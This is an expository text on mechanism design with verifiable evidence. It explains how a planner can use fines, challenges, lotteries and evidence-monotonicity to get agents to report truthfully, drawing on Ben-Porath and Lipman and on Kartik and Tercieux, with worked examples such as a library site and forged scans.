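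Moore and Repullo, in *Nash Implementation*, call two-agent problems the leading case for applications to contracts and bargaining. These problems are also harder, because when two claims conflict, the planner cannot use a majority to tell who is lying. Moore and Repullo worked out exactly when implementation is possible with two agents and no evidence. Evidence makes the planner's job easier because it can refute one agent's claim but not the other's.

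There are *n* agents, and money is measured in units large enough that every change of outcome is worth less than 1 to every agent. The planner carries out the outcome that corresponds to agent 1's claim and imposes four kinds of payment.

| Payment | When agent *i* pays | Amount | With two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation payment | Another agent's evidence refutes *i*'s claim, and *i*'s evidence doesn't refute that agent's claim | 2*n* + 1, to that agent | 5 |
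| Support fine | Some agent, possibly *i*, presents less than he could prove if *i*'s claim were true | *n* | 2 |
| Consistency fine | Another agent's claim implies different evidence for *i* than *i*'s own claim does | 1 for each such agent | 1 |
| Disclosure fine | Some agent presents less than he could prove if some agent's claim were true | The share of all states that *i*'s evidence leaves open | At most 1 |

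Suppose the threat to the environment in the building project is medium. The firm has a report that proves {medium, high}, and the organisation can prove nothing. The firm values the full project at 0.8, the smaller one at 0.4 and no project at 0, while the organisation values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The firm is agent 1, so its claim decides the outcome.

We can start from a joint lie and follow each agent's reasons to abandon it.

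| Firm's message | Organisation's claim | Firm's total | Organisation's total | Who gains by changing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low", without its report | "Low" | 0.8 | 0 | The firm, by showing its report |
| "Low", with its report | "Low" | 5.8 | −5 | The organisation, by claiming "medium" |
| "Low", with its report | "Medium" | −0.2 | 0 | The firm, by claiming "medium" |
| "Medium", with its report | "Medium" | 0.4 | 0.4 | Nobody |

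In the first row the firm has what it wants, but it can earn 5 more by refuting the organisation's claim. The organisation tells the truth to avoid paying. The two claims then imply different evidence for the firm, since it would have no report if the threat were low. The firm pays the consistency fine of 1, which is more than the 0.4 it gains from the larger project, so it tells the truth as well.

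Oddly, the firm in the second row profits from a report that contradicts its own claim. Banerjee and colleagues don't punish agents for contradicting themselves because they want the planner to get all the evidence first, since the other checks depend on it.

The organisation would prefer the government to believe that the threat is high. When the threat is medium, neither agent can refute that claim, but neither can support it, because both would have conclusive proof if it were true. Suppose both claim "high" and the firm shows its report. Each pays the support fine of 2, and the disclosure fine costs the firm 2/3 and the organisation 1. If the organisation switches to "medium", it avoids the support fine of 2 and pays a consistency fine of 1, so it gains by telling the truth, although the firm's claim still decides the outcome.

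This last step works only if the firm shows its report. Without the report, "medium" would lack support too, and the organisation would still have to pay 2 after switching. The firm shows the report because doing so reduces its disclosure fine from 1 to 2/3.

### Why the payments add up

The general proof eliminates three kinds of lie in turn. The order matters because each step uses what the earlier ones have established.

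The first step is to rule out lies that another agent can refute. An agent never loses by presenting more evidence, and he earns 2*n* + 1 for refuting a lie, so anyone who can refute a lie will do so, even if the liar tells it only occasionally. Telling the truth instead saves the liar at least 2*n* + 1. His losses from switching total less than that: less than 1 from the change of outcome, at most *n* from the support fine, at most *n* − 1 from the consistency fines and at most 1 from the disclosure fine.

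Now consider a lie that nobody can refute. If it were true, somebody would have more evidence than he actually has, so the lie always lacks support. This triggers the disclosure fine, and everyone presents all his evidence to reduce it. The truth then has full support. A liar who switches to the truth avoids the support fine of *n* and loses less than 1 + (*n* − 1) = *n*.

The only lies left are those that only the liar's own evidence could refute. Anyone who withholds evidence now fails to support the other agents' claims and triggers the disclosure fine, so everyone presents all their evidence. To avoid the support fine, each agent then makes a claim that fits everyone else's evidence. Every claim except the liar's own therefore describes his evidence correctly. He pays *n* − 1 in consistency fines, which is at least 1 and so more than he could gain from the outcome.

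Each step applies to any lie that an agent tells with positive probability, so the result covers mixed strategies. All agents then tell the truth and present all their evidence, and nobody pays.

This simpler mechanism needs larger fines. In the scan case, where the stakes were 10 thousand dollars, the challenge mechanism worked with a fine of 12 thousand. Under the simpler rules, the unit of money has to be more than 10 thousand dollars, so the refutation payment comes to more than 50 thousand. The planner also has to know what evidence each agent would have in each state, or she can't tell whether a claim has support. Agents don't have to predict how a rival will respond to a challenge, but they still have to reason through several steps. In the example, the firm gives up its lie only because it expects the organisation to tell the truth.

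### Can the fines be small with two agents?

In general, the payments can't be made arbitrarily small. Ben-Porath and Lipman show this with an example that matches the scan case, in which there are only two possible awards and the parties want opposite ones. In this example, no mechanism implements the judge's goal if every transfer is less than half of what is at stake.

With awards of 15 and 5 thousand dollars, half the stakes is 5 thousand. If a mechanism worked with smaller transfers, it would have an equilibrium for a mild injury in which the plaintiff receives 5 thousand. Against the defendant's strategy in that equilibrium, nothing the plaintiff does can get her the larger award with a probability of one half or more. If something could, her expected award would be at least 10 thousand, and she would still have more than 5 thousand after a fine of less than 5 thousand. She would then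 gain by changing her strategy, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

Now suppose the injury is severe. The defendant can play the same strategy as before and withhold the scan. The plaintiff has no new moves, so she still gets the larger award less than half the time. The defendant's expected award payment is therefore less than 10, and with a fine of less than 5 he loses less than 15 in total. But the judge's goal requires the defendant to pay exactly 15. He would do better by acting as if the injury were mild, so the mechanism fails.

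Banerjee and colleagues' result for two agents doesn't contradict this, because their fines are several times the stakes. They also have a theorem with arbitrarily small transfers, but it requires at least three agents and a planner who can decide by lottery. A lottery alone wouldn't make small transfers sufficient for two agents, because the argument above depends only on the probability of each award and the expected payments.

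### Splitting the stakes into a thousand pieces

The theorem with small transfers uses an idea from Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima. If a lie can change the outcome only with a small probability, a small fine is enough to deter it.

Each agent presents evidence once but claims a state many times. There is an initial claim, a second claim, and then one claim for each of *K* rounds. With a small probability, the planner decides the outcome by applying the original mechanism to the initial claims and the evidence. Otherwise she picks one of the *K* rounds at random and follows the claim that all the agents, or all but one, made in that round. (If there is no such claim, she uses an outcome fixed in advance.)

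The initial claims are true for the same reasons as before. They have only a small influence on the outcome, but the planner shrinks the original fines in the same proportion. She then adds three new ones. Suppose that no outcome is worth more than 1 million dollars to anyone and that *K* is 1,000. The following amounts satisfy the conditions in the proof:

- An agent pays 2,000 dollars if his second claim differs from the next agent's initial claim.
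- If all the second claims agree, an agent pays 1,100 dollars for departing from them in a round before anyone else has done so in an earlier one.
- An agent pays 10 dollars for each round in which he is the only dissenter.

Since the initial claims are true, the 2,000-dollar fine makes the second claims true as well. In any single round, a lie has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the outcome, so it is worth at most 1,000 dollars. Being among the first to lie costs an agent 1,100 dollars. Telling the truth in that round would lose him at most 10 dollars, even if it made him the only dissenter. If he is the only liar in the round, his lie doesn't affect the outcome, and the 10-dollar fine is enough to deter it. Since no agent is willing to be among the first to lie, no one lies in any round.

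The most an agent could owe in new fines is 2,000 + 1,100 + 1,000 × 10 = 13,100 dollars, a little over 1 per cent of the stakes. By using more rounds, the planner can make the total as small as she likes. The small-transfer result then no longer needs the integer game, but the agents have to fill in a very long form, and the planner must be willing to leave the decision to chance.

### Why small payments need simultaneous moves

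Ben-Porath and Lipman show that their challenge mechanism, which has neither integers nor long forms, cannot in general be run with small fines, even with three agents. Suppose the scan case also includes a friend of the plaintiff, who has no evidence and also values the larger award at 10 thousand dollars more than the smaller one. If the parties move one at a time, each seeing the earlier moves, and every transfer is below 5 thousand dollars, the judge again cannot achieve the goal.

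To see why, suppose the rules lead to the smaller award when the injury is mild, and consider the last move. If the plaintiff or her friend makes it, none of her options can lead to the larger award, because she would take any that did. Transfers below 5 can't make up for a difference of 10. She has the same options when the injury is severe, so the smaller award results then too. If the defendant moves last, he has an option that leads to the smaller award, and he prefers it to any option that leads to the larger one. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier move shows that the smaller award results in both states.

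When people move one at a time, at some point the payments have to outweigh what someone could gain by choosing the outcome. Nora's 2 dollars didn't have to, because the other two neighbours' claims had already settled where the company would dig. Ben-Porath and Lipman leave open how much a planner could achieve with successive moves and small transfers if she could also use lotteries.

### Doing without payments

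Without transfers, a planner may fail no matter how many agents there are. For example, the plaintiff might have any number of friends who all want the larger award and have no evidence. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that no mechanism without transfers would then implement the judge's goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if it has many stages and lets several people move at once.

Suppose that a mechanism gives the smaller award when the injury is mild, and that everyone behaves the same way when it is severe. The defendant gets the award he likes best, so he has no reason to produce the scan. The others have the same options as in the mild state, where none of those options helped them. The smaller award is therefore an equilibrium outcome in the severe state too. Under the rules of Theorem 2, a one-cent reward would upset this equilibrium, because if everyone else claimed that the injury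 was mild, the defendant could show the scan and collect the cent without increasing the award.

When the planner is dividing goods, she can use the goods themselves, instead of transfers, as rewards and punishments. Theorem 3 covers two or more agents who each want more for themselves and don't care what the others get. At least one good must be divisible, and *f* must always give every agent at least some minimum amount of it. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that a mechanism with successive moves and no transfers can then implement any measurable *f*, even if the evidence isn't normal.

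For example, suppose a head office is dividing a budget of 100 between two departments. If department 1 has a surplus from last year, the office wants to give it 30 and department 2 the other 70. If it doesn't, each should get 50. Both departments know whether there is a surplus. Department 1 can prove it has one by showing a bank balance, but it can't prove it has none.

Department 1 claims that it has a surplus or that it doesn't, and department 2 accepts or challenges the claim. If department 2 accepts, the office divides the budget accordingly. If it challenges, the amounts departments 1 and 2 receive depend on what department 1 shows.

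| Amounts for departments 1 and 2 | It claimed "surplus" | It claimed "no surplus" |
|---|---|---|
| It shows the balance | 1, 0 | 1, 99 |
| It shows nothing | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

After a challenge, department 1 shows the balance if it can, because 1 is better than nothing. Department 2 therefore gets 99 or 100 by challenging a false claim and nothing by challenging a true one, so it challenges only false claims. Department 1 gets 30 or 50 by telling the truth and at most 1 by lying.

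The minimum amount matters because the threat works only on agents who have something to lose. If the office wanted to give department 1 nothing when that department had a surplus, the department could deny the surplus without risk. With only two departments, the office must also be prepared to leave 99 or all 100 of the budget unspent after an unjustified challenge, though it could give that money to a third department if there were one.

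## How do evidence and preferences work together?

A joint lie can fail because of what someone wants, as when Bob asks for coal, or what someone can prove, as when Nora sends her photograph. Maskin's monotonicity condition covers objections like Bob's, and measurability covers those like Nora's. Kartik and Tercieux found a condition that covers both, so a planner can use preferences to tell some states apart and evidence for others.

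### A library that needs both

In one of Kartik and Tercieux's examples, only one of the four agents has any evidence. To give it a story, suppose a region has to build a library at one of four sites: West, Market, Station or East. Four councillors know the state. Ruth and Sam always like West best and East least, while Tom and Una always like East best and West least. All four agree on whether Market or Station is better, but their answer depends on the state.

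The ground at Market may be firm or soft. If it is firm, Ruth has a survey that proves it. If it is soft, nobody can prove anything. The region wants to build at Market if the ground is firm and the councillors prefer Market to Station, and at Station otherwise. Three states are possible.

| State | Better middle site | Ground at Market | Ruth has the survey | Desired site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
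| A | Market | Firm | Yes | Market |
| B | Station | Firm | Yes | Station |
| C | Market | Soft | No | Station |

Let *u_i(a, s)* be agent *i*'s payoff from outcome *a* in state *s*. A social choice function *f* is Maskin-monotonic if the following holds for every pair of states *s* and *s′*:

If *u_i(f(s), s)* ≥ *u_i(a, s)* implies *u_i(f(s), s′)* ≥ *u_i(a, s′)* for every agent *i* and every outcome *a*, then *f(s)* = *f(s′)*.

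Whenever the goal changes between states, *f(s)* has to fall in somebody's ranking. States A and B pass this test, because Market falls below Station when the state changes from A to B, and Station falls below Market when it changes back. States A and C fail it, because each of the four councillors ranks the sites the same way in both.

Ruth's survey distinguishes A from C, but the evidence is the same in A and B, so the region's goal also fails measurability. A mechanism can still implement the goal even though it satisfies neither condition.

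### Ranking packages instead of outcomes

Kartik and Tercieux combine the two conditions by having each agent rank packages, where a package consists of an outcome and the item of evidence that he himself presents. Let *U_i(a, e, s)* be his payoff in state *s* when the outcome is *a* and he presents *e*. Ruth ranks the sites the same way in A and C, but she ranks packages differently, because in C presenting a survey she doesn't have would lower her payoff by more than any site could raise it.

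A social choice function *f* is evidence-monotonic if the planner can pick an item *e\*_i(s)* for each agent in each state such that:

- presenting *e\*_i(s)* costs agent *i* nothing in state *s*; and
- for every *s* and *s′*, if *U_i(f(s), e\*_i(s), s)* ≥ *U_i(a, e, s)* implies *U_i(f(s), e\*_i(s), s′)* ≥ *U_i(a, e, s′)* for every agent *i*, outcome *a* and item *e*, then *f(s)* = *f(s′)*.

The second part is Maskin's condition applied to packages instead of outcomes. Wherever the goal changes, some agent's package must fall in his ranking. If nobody has any evidence, the two conditions are the same. As long as each agent's cost of presenting evidence doesn't depend on the outcome, every Maskin-monotonic goal is also evidence-monotonic.

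In the library example, let Ruth's item be the survey in A and B and nothing in C. When the state changes from A to C, her package of Market with the survey falls in her ranking because she no longer has the survey. When the state changes from C to A, her package is Station with no evidence. She would reject West with the survey in C because she can't produce the survey, but in A she prefers that package to her own. The councillors' rankings of Market and Station cover changes between A and B.

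### Why every successful mechanism needs it

If some mechanism implements *f* in Nash equilibrium, then *f* is evidence-monotonic (Theorem 1). To prove this, suppose that a mechanism implements *f*, and let *e\*_i(s)* be the item that agent *i* presents in one fixed equilibrium for each state *s*. These items are costless to present, because Kartik and Tercieux count a mechanism as successful only if no agent bears a cost for evidence in equilibrium.

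Suppose that the state changes from *s* to *s′* without any agent's package falling in his ranking, and that the agents do exactly what they did in *s*. In *s*, each agent liked his own package at least as much as any other he could have obtained by changing his message or his evidence, since otherwise he would have made the change. His own package hasn't fallen, so the same is true in *s′*. The agents' behaviour is therefore an equilibrium in *s′* too, and its outcome is *f(s)*. But every equilibrium in *s′* gives *f(s′)*, so *f(s)* = *f(s′)*, as evidence-monotonicity requires.

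The argument assumes only that the rules work, so a more elaborate integer game can't avoid its conclusion. A stricter standard of equilibrium might, because the old behaviour could remain a Nash equilibrium in *s′* but be ruled out by subgame perfection.

### A mechanism that hears both objections

Theorem 2 is close to a converse. If there are at least three agents and the environment is economic, a planner can implement every evidence-monotonic *f* in Nash equilibrium. An environment is economic if, whatever the state, the outcome and the evidence, at least two agents would each prefer some other package to the one they have. This is true whenever everyone wants more money, because at most one person can have all of it. Arbitrarily small transfers that add up to zero are enough to make an environment economic.

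The mechanism is a version of Repullo's in which each agent presents an item of evidence along with his state, outcome and integer.

1. If everyone names the same state *s*, the outcome *f(s)* and the same integer, and each agent presents *e\*_i(s)*, the planner carries out *f(s)*.
2. If exactly one agent departs from this, the planner supposes that the others are right about *s*. She compares the package the dissenter was supposed to have with the outcome he names and the item he presents. If he would strictly prefer the second package in *s*, she carries out *f(s)* anyway. If not, she gives him the outcome he named.
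3. In every other case, the agent with the largest integer gets the outcome he named.

The second rule lets both Bob and Nora object. If the others were right, Bob would prefer gas to coal, so the planner grants his request. Nora could not have sent her photograph if the others were right, so the planner can grant her any outcome she names.

The library needs both kinds of objection.

| True state | Joint claim | Resulting site | What defeats the claim |
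|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Station | Any councillor asks for Market, which he would like less than Station in B |
| A | C | Station | Ruth shows the survey and asks for West |
| B | A | Market | Any councillor asks for Station, which he would like less than Market in A |
| C | A | Market | Ruth has no survey, so she can't support the claim |

Confusing B with C does no harm, since the region wants Station in both. Telling the truth is an equilibrium because the planner grants a lone dissenter only packages that, if the others are right, he likes no better than his own.

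That leaves disagreements. Under rule 2, everyone except the dissenter could trigger the integer game, name the largest number and choose any outcome. Such an equilibrium could exist only if all of these agents, who are all but one of the group, already had their favourite packages. An economic environment rules this out, and the same reasoning applies under rule 3. (This proof covers only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, but Kartik and Tercieux say that known techniques extend it to mixed strategies.)

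When evidence is hard, Theorem 3 replaces the assumption of an economic environment with Maskin's weaker requirement of no veto power. Agents can then disagree in equilibrium, but only if all but one of them get their favourite outcome. No veto power means that the planner wants that outcome too, so such an equilibrium is harmless. Maskin's sufficiency theorem is the special case in which nobody has evidence.

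This substitution doesn't work for evidence that is merely expensive. In Kartik and Tercieux's counterexample, any mechanism that gets the outcomes right has an equilibrium in which one agent spends money on evidence to bring about the outcome that everybody likes best. The other two agents have no reason to deviate. The planner gets the outcome she wants, but the agent has wasted his money, and Kartik and Tercieux's definition of implementation doesn't allow such waste.

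### Two agents and a threat

When there are only two agents, the planner can't rely on a majority. In a 2010 draft, Kartik and Tercieux show that she can still succeed if, among other conditions, there is some outcome that both agents always like less than anything she might want.

Their example concerns the quantity of a public good. Suppose two mayors are planning a shared park. The first mayor's ideal size is between 2 and 3 hectares, the second's is between 5 and 6, and each likes a size less the further it is from his ideal. The planner wants the midpoint of the two ideals. Each mayor can prove that his ideal lies in any range that contains it, including a range of a single number.

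This goal isn't Maskin-monotonic. If the first mayor's ideal rises from 2.5 to 3 while the second's stays at 5, the midpoint rises from 3.75 to 4. But 3.75 is now closer to the first mayor's ideal and hasn't fallen in either mayor's ranking.

With the evidence, a simple mechanism makes the midpoint the only equilibrium outcome. If both mayors prove their exact ideals, the planner builds the midpoint. If only one does, she builds an absurdly large park of 100 hectares. If neither does, the mayor who names the larger integer chooses the size. If only one mayor withholds his proof, he would rather show it than get 100 hectares. If both withhold, the loser always wants to name a larger integer.

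### Missing evidence and new evidence

Checking every package in every pair of states is tedious. For hard evidence, Proposition 2 gives an equivalent condition that separates what agents want from what they can prove. Suppose the planner wants different outcomes in *s* and *s′*, but *f(s)* doesn't fall in anyone's ranking of outcomes when the state changes from *s* to *s′*. Then at least one of these must hold:

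- Some agent cannot present *e\*_i(s)* in *s′*.
- Some agent has an item in *s′* that he lacks in *s*, and in *s′* he prefers some outcome to *f(s)*.

Both cases concern the risk that everyone will claim *s* when the truth is *s′*. In the first, the agents can't support the lie because at least one of them lacks the evidence it requires. In the second, they can support it, but one of them can expose it and would gain by doing so if the planner rewarded him. For every pair of states, one of these must hold both for this lie and for the reverse lie, claiming *s′* when the truth is *s*, though it may be a different one for each.

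Kartik and Tercieux apply this to a principal who divides a fixed sum according to what people have produced. Suppose a farmer has 100 dollars to divide among three fruit pickers, Ada, Ben and Cal. The pickers know how many baskets each of them filled, but the farmer doesn't. A picker can show any number of baskets up to the number she filled. All three want as much money as possible in every state, so their preferences don't help the farmer.

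Let *e\*_i(s)* be all the baskets that picker *i* filled in state *s*, and suppose Ada filled six. If the pickers claim she filled seven, she can't show the seventh. If they claim she filled four, she can refute the claim by showing a fifth, and the farmer can reward her as long as she wouldn't already get all 100 dollars under the claim. The same is true of Ben and Cal. Every goal that never gives one picker all the money is therefore evidence-monotonic, and with three pickers the farmer can implement it.

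The goal doesn't have to favour hard work. Suppose the farmer wants to give 50 dollars to whoever filled the fewest baskets and 25 to each of the others. If everyone pretended that Ada had filled none, she would get 50 dollars instead of 25. But she would get even more by showing a basket and asking for all 100. The farmer has to be willing to pay the 100 but never does so in equilibrium.

### When the only witness is already satisfied

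A goal can fail the condition on rewards even when the evidence is good. In the library example, suppose the region wants West instead of Station whenever Market is unsuitable. If we leave out state B, the councillors always prefer Market to Station, and the remaining states differ only in whether the ground is firm. The region now wants Market in state A and West in state C.

In state A, all four councillors could claim that the ground is soft, and the region would then choose West. Tom and Una hate this, but they have no evidence, and they would also make any request in C that they might make in A. Only Ruth can expose the lie, but West is her favourite site and the region has nothing better to offer her, so she keeps the survey to herself. No mechanism therefore implements the goal in Nash equilibrium.

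The survey still separates the two states, so the new goal is measurable. The earlier goal worked because the false claim led to Station, and the region could reward Ruth by giving her West. A small payment would also solve the problem, since Ruth would rather have West and some money than West alone. The judge in the scan case faces the same difficulty when she can't use transfers.

Kartik and Tercieux define a condition, non-satiation, that guarantees a reward is always available. A goal satisfies it if no outcome the planner might want is ever any agent's favourite. The condition holds automatically if the planner can make even tiny payments beyond what the goal calls for. When it holds, she can check the evidence and the preferences separately, without asking whether the person who holds the evidence has something to gain.

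### Two faults and time for one report

Evidence-monotonicity requires the planner to pick a single item of evidence for each agent in each state, and the same choice must work against every other state. The next example shows how much this matters.

Suppose a bridge has collapsed. The steel was faulty, or the bolts were, or both, or neither. Three engineers know which of these is true, but their rankings of the inquiry's possible findings don't depend on it. One of them, Ines, has a laboratory report for each fault that exists, but she has time to present only one. The other two have no evidence.

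| State | What Ines can present |
|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing |
| Steel only | Nothing, or the steel report |
| Bolts only | Nothing, or the bolt report |
| Both | Nothing, or the steel report, or the bolt report |

No two rows are the same, so every goal is measurable. Suppose the inquiry wants a different finding in each state, and Ines presents the steel report in equilibrium when both parts are faulty. The engineers can behave in exactly the same way when only the steel is faulty, because she still has the report and nobody has any new evidence to object with. The inquiry then wrongly finds that both parts were faulty. If Ines instead presents the bolt report when both parts are faulty, the same problem arises when only the bolts are faulty. If she presents nothing, it arises in all three of the other states.

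The inquiry can succeed only if it wants the same finding for "both" as for "steel only" or "bolts only". This condition is also sufficient if non-satiation and no veto power hold.

The example is adapted from Kartik and Tercieux, who instead let every expert prove one of the two propositions. Their conclusion doesn't follow under that assumption, because Ines could present the steel report while a colleague presents the bolt report, which is possible only if both parts are faulty. The argument works if just one expert has evidence. Their next example relies on combining evidence from two agents, who can both present the same item in only one of three states, although neither agent's item alone rules out both of the other states.

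Kartik and Tercieux generalize this difficulty by comparing a state with a set of other states. Let *E(s)* be the set of combinations of evidence, one item from each agent, that the agents can present in state *s*. Then *s* is distinguishable from a set of states Ω if, for every subset Ω′ of Ω, *E(s)* differs from the union of the sets *E(s′)* for all *s′* in Ω′.

For the bridge, *E*(both) contains three items: the steel report, the bolt report and presenting nothing. (The other engineers' empty submissions make no difference.) The union of *E*(steel only) and *E*(bolts only) contains the same three items. "Both" is therefore distinguishable from either state alone but not from the two together, because whatever Ines presents, at least one of those two states remains possible.

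Proposition 3 uses this idea to specify exactly which evidence a planner needs. Preferences fail to separate a state *s* from any state *s′* in which the planner wants something other than *f(s)*, although *f(s)* hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. If *f* satisfies non-satiation, it is evidence-monotonic exactly when every *s* is distinguishable from the set of all such *s′*.

Normal evidence removes the difficulty. If Ines could present both reports together, that single submission would rule out every other state. More generally, suppose each agent presents the item that proves everything he can prove in *s*. If this combination is also available in some *s′*, then so is all the other evidence from *s*. So if *E(s)* were the union of several other sets *E(s′)*, one of those sets would have to contain all of *E(s)*. Since that set is also part of the union, it would equal *E(s)*. It is therefore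 enough to tell states apart in pairs.

Taking turns would also remove it. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's challenge mechanism, Ines would hear which state she needed to rule out before choosing her report, whereas when everyone moves at once she has to choose without knowing.

In the 2010 draft, Kartik and Tercieux also use distinguishability to compare bodies of evidence, calling one more informative than another if it distinguishes a state from a set of states whenever the other does. With at least three agents, non-satiation and no veto power, a planner with more informative evidence can implement everything she could implement with less informative evidence. The inquiry's evidence would become more informative if a second engineer had the same two reports as Ines and could also present only one, even though he could prove nothing that she couldn't.

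### Would the planner gain by dictating the evidence?

Each agent decides what evidence to present, but evidence-monotonicity treats that evidence as part of the outcome, as though the planner could choose it. A more powerful planner could listen to what the agents say and then dictate both the outcome and the evidence each must present. She would face Maskin's original problem, with packages of an outcome and evidence in place of outcomes alone.

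By Theorem 4, a goal is evidence-monotonic if and only if the planner can attach free evidence to each desired outcome in a way that makes the resulting goal for packages Maskin-monotonic. (She may have to accept several combinations of evidence in the same state.) From this and their earlier theorems, Kartik and Tercieux conclude that, in an economic environment with three or more agents, the planner can implement exactly the same goals whether or not she can dictate evidence.

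The power to order agents to present particular evidence doesn't help the planner, even though without it she has to persuade people to show things they would rather hide. Each agent cares only about the outcome and his own evidence. In Maskin's mechanism for packages, everyone would name evidence for everyone, but the planner can change the rules so that each agent names only his own item. She can always assign him that item, whether or not he agrees with the others, and the incentives still work. Since she never orders anyone to present something he hasn't chosen, she can leave the choice to each agent.

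Outside economic environments, dictating evidence can help. Suppose three fishers share a boat and want to go to whichever of two bays has the fish. The ministry wants to send them to the other bay so that the stock can recover. The skipper has a photograph that shows which bay the fish are in, but he can choose to present nothing.

If presenting evidence is voluntary, the ministry can't succeed. For any combination of messages in which the skipper presents nothing, the rules have to send the boat somewhere, say to the north bay. If the fish are there, all three fishers have what they want, so nobody changes his message. If the rules send the boat south, the same thing happens when the fish are in the south.

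If the ministry could dictate what evidence the skipper presents, it would ask him where the fish are, send the boat to the other bay and order him to hand over a photograph of the fish in the bay he named. If he lied, he would get the bay he wants but have to produce a photograph that doesn't exist. The model assumes that no catch would make up for this, so he tells the truth. Kartik and Tercieux note that in this example it would also be enough to require him to present some evidence. The environment isn't economic because all three fishers have the same favourite outcome.

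### What the planner pays for the sharper condition

Evidence-monotonicity allows some goals that measurability rules out, such as the library's, where two states have the same evidence but different preferences. It also rules out some measurable goals because the planner has no way to reward people for presenting evidence. Kartik and Tercieux show that, with fixed preferences and normal evidence, the planner has to want the same outcome in *s* and *s′* if everyone whose evidence differs between the two states has additional evidence in *s′* but already regards *f(s)* as the best outcome in *s′*. Ben-Porath and Lipman avoid this restriction by assuming that the planner can make payments. With payments, fixed preferences and normal evidence, evidence-monotonicity and measurability coincide.

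In their 2010 draft, Kartik and Tercieux described Ben-Porath and Lipman's Theorem 2 as "strictly subsumed" by their own results. Ben-Porath and Lipman agree that using preferences as well as evidence strengthens some of their results, but point out that doing so gives up their mechanisms' robustness to mistakes about preferences.

A mistake about one councillor's preferences can let him overturn an honest report. In the library example, suppose the state is B and all four councillors say so, but Tom secretly prefers Market to Station. He asks for Market. The region believes that he would like Market less than Station in B, so it grants his request under rule 2.

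The water company doesn't face this risk because it ignores any lone objection made without evidence. The region can't do that. Ruth has the same survey in states A and B, so the region can learn where to build only from the councillors' preferences.

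## What if evidence can be forged, or an agent paid to withhold it?

So far, an item of evidence has been either free or impossible to present. In practice, a scan costs money to obtain, and someone with the right software can fake one. Hard evidence is the extreme case in which genuine items are free and forgeries are prohibitively expensive.

Ben-Porath and Lipman show that their results still hold if agents can forge evidence, as long as forging costs something, however little. The simplest rules, however, work only if forging costs more than the forger could gain. For example, suppose a judge awards the lowest damage consistent with the plaintiff's receipts. A plaintiff with damage of $10,000 could gain $40,000 by forging receipts for $50,000, so the rule fails unless forging costs more than $40,000.

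### The reward has to fit between two costs

In the challenge mechanism, a challenged defendant pays $12,000 if he presents a scan and $13,000 if he doesn't. The plaintiff receives $12,000 if the defendant's response contradicts the defendant's claim and pays $12,000 if it is consistent with it. The award depends on the defendant's claim, whether or not he presents a scan, so a scan saves him only the $1,000 reward, and he won't forge one if forging costs more than that. If forging costs only $50, the judge can still deter it by lowering the reward to $20.

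Ben-Porath and Lipman assume that genuine evidence is free. If it isn't, the reward also has to cover its cost, or a defendant with a real scan won't show it. Let *κ* be the cost of showing a genuine scan, *δ* the cost of forging one and *ε* the reward. The mechanism works if

*κ* < *ε* < *δ*.

The next table keeps the reward at 1 and varies the two costs.

| Cost of a genuine scan | Cost of a forged scan | If challenged, he shows a scan | She challenges | He claims | Award |
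|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | only if the injury is severe | false claims | the truth | correct |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | always | "mild" | "severe" | always 15 |
| 2 | 3 | never | "severe" | "mild" | always 5 |

In the second row, the defendant forges evidence against himself. Suppose the injury is mild and he says so. The plaintiff challenges him, and he fakes a scan because a fake costs him 0.5 and saves him 1. The scan contradicts his honest claim, so she wins 12. His total loss is 5 + 12 + 0.5 = 17.5. He would rather claim the injury is severe and pay 15.

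In the third row, a defendant who admits that the injury is severe would lose 15 + 13 = 28, because the plaintiff would challenge him and he wouldn't spend 2 on a scan to save 1. If he claims that the injury is mild, she doesn't dare challenge him, and he pays 5.

If forging is cheaper than genuine proof, no reward satisfies the condition. (A judge who knew this could, in principle, treat a scan as a sign that the injury was mild. What matters is that the cost differs between the states and that she knows which way.)

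When forging is very cheap, the reward has to be very small, which makes the mechanism more fragile. With a reward of 20 dollars, a plaintiff who challenges a lie risks losing 12,000 dollars if the defendant is unwilling to produce a scan to save 20 dollars.

The water company's rules need a separate argument because the neighbours send their evidence together with their claims. When Omar couldn't fake a photograph, the three neighbours couldn't pretend that the leak was at his house. Now that he can fake one, they can pretend this, but Omar does better by leaving out the fake. The other two still agree, so the company digs in the same place and he saves the cost of forging.

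A neighbour could also use fake evidence to contradict true reports. If there is no leak and everyone says so, Nora could send a fake photograph and collect 2 dollars. She won't if faking costs more than 2 dollars, but if it costs 1 dollar she will, and honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

### A slight dislike of lying

Kartik and Tercieux allow evidence to have any cost, but they use Nash equilibrium and don't let agents spend anything on evidence in equilibrium. Under these requirements, a tiny cost can make every goal achievable, or it can rule out a goal that would be achievable with hard evidence.

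A preference for honesty helps the planner. Suppose an agent's only evidence is his own report of the state, and he feels a little discomfort if the report is false. Every goal is then evidence-monotonic, meaning that whenever the desired outcome changes, some agent's package of outcome and evidence falls in his ranking. When the state changes from *s* to *s′*, the agent ranks *f(s)* with a report of *s* below *f(s)* with a report of *s′*, because the outcome is the same and the second report is now the honest one. Kartik and Tercieux conclude that, with three or more agents in an economic environment, a planner can implement any goal as long as at least one agent in each state minds lying.

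For example, suppose the trial has no scan, but a nurse also knows how bad the injury is. She would give up 1 dollar to avoid lying, and the judge can make small payments. If the nurse and both parties claim that a severe injury is mild, the nurse can change her report to "severe" while still asking for the smaller award. Under Kartik and Tercieux's rules, the judge grants this request because, if the injury really were mild, the nurse would rather join the others' report than make it. The award stays the same and the nurse no longer has to lie, so the joint lie isn't an equilibrium. This works even though she might well lie for 2 dollars, because here lying earns her nothing.

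Ben-Porath and Lipman point out that this amounts to assuming that in every state someone can prove exactly what the state is, although he could forge the proof at a small cost. This is a much stronger assumption than measurability. The argument also depends on the agent regarding a false report to the planner as a lie. An agent who sees it as a bluff in a card game may feel no discomfort.

Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2014), in *Simple mechanisms and preferences for honesty*, found that two agents are enough if the planner's options satisfy a condition they call separable punishment. Their mechanism implements any social choice function in two rounds of eliminating strictly dominated strategies. In each round, agents rule out choices that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and the second round considers only the choices that survived the first.

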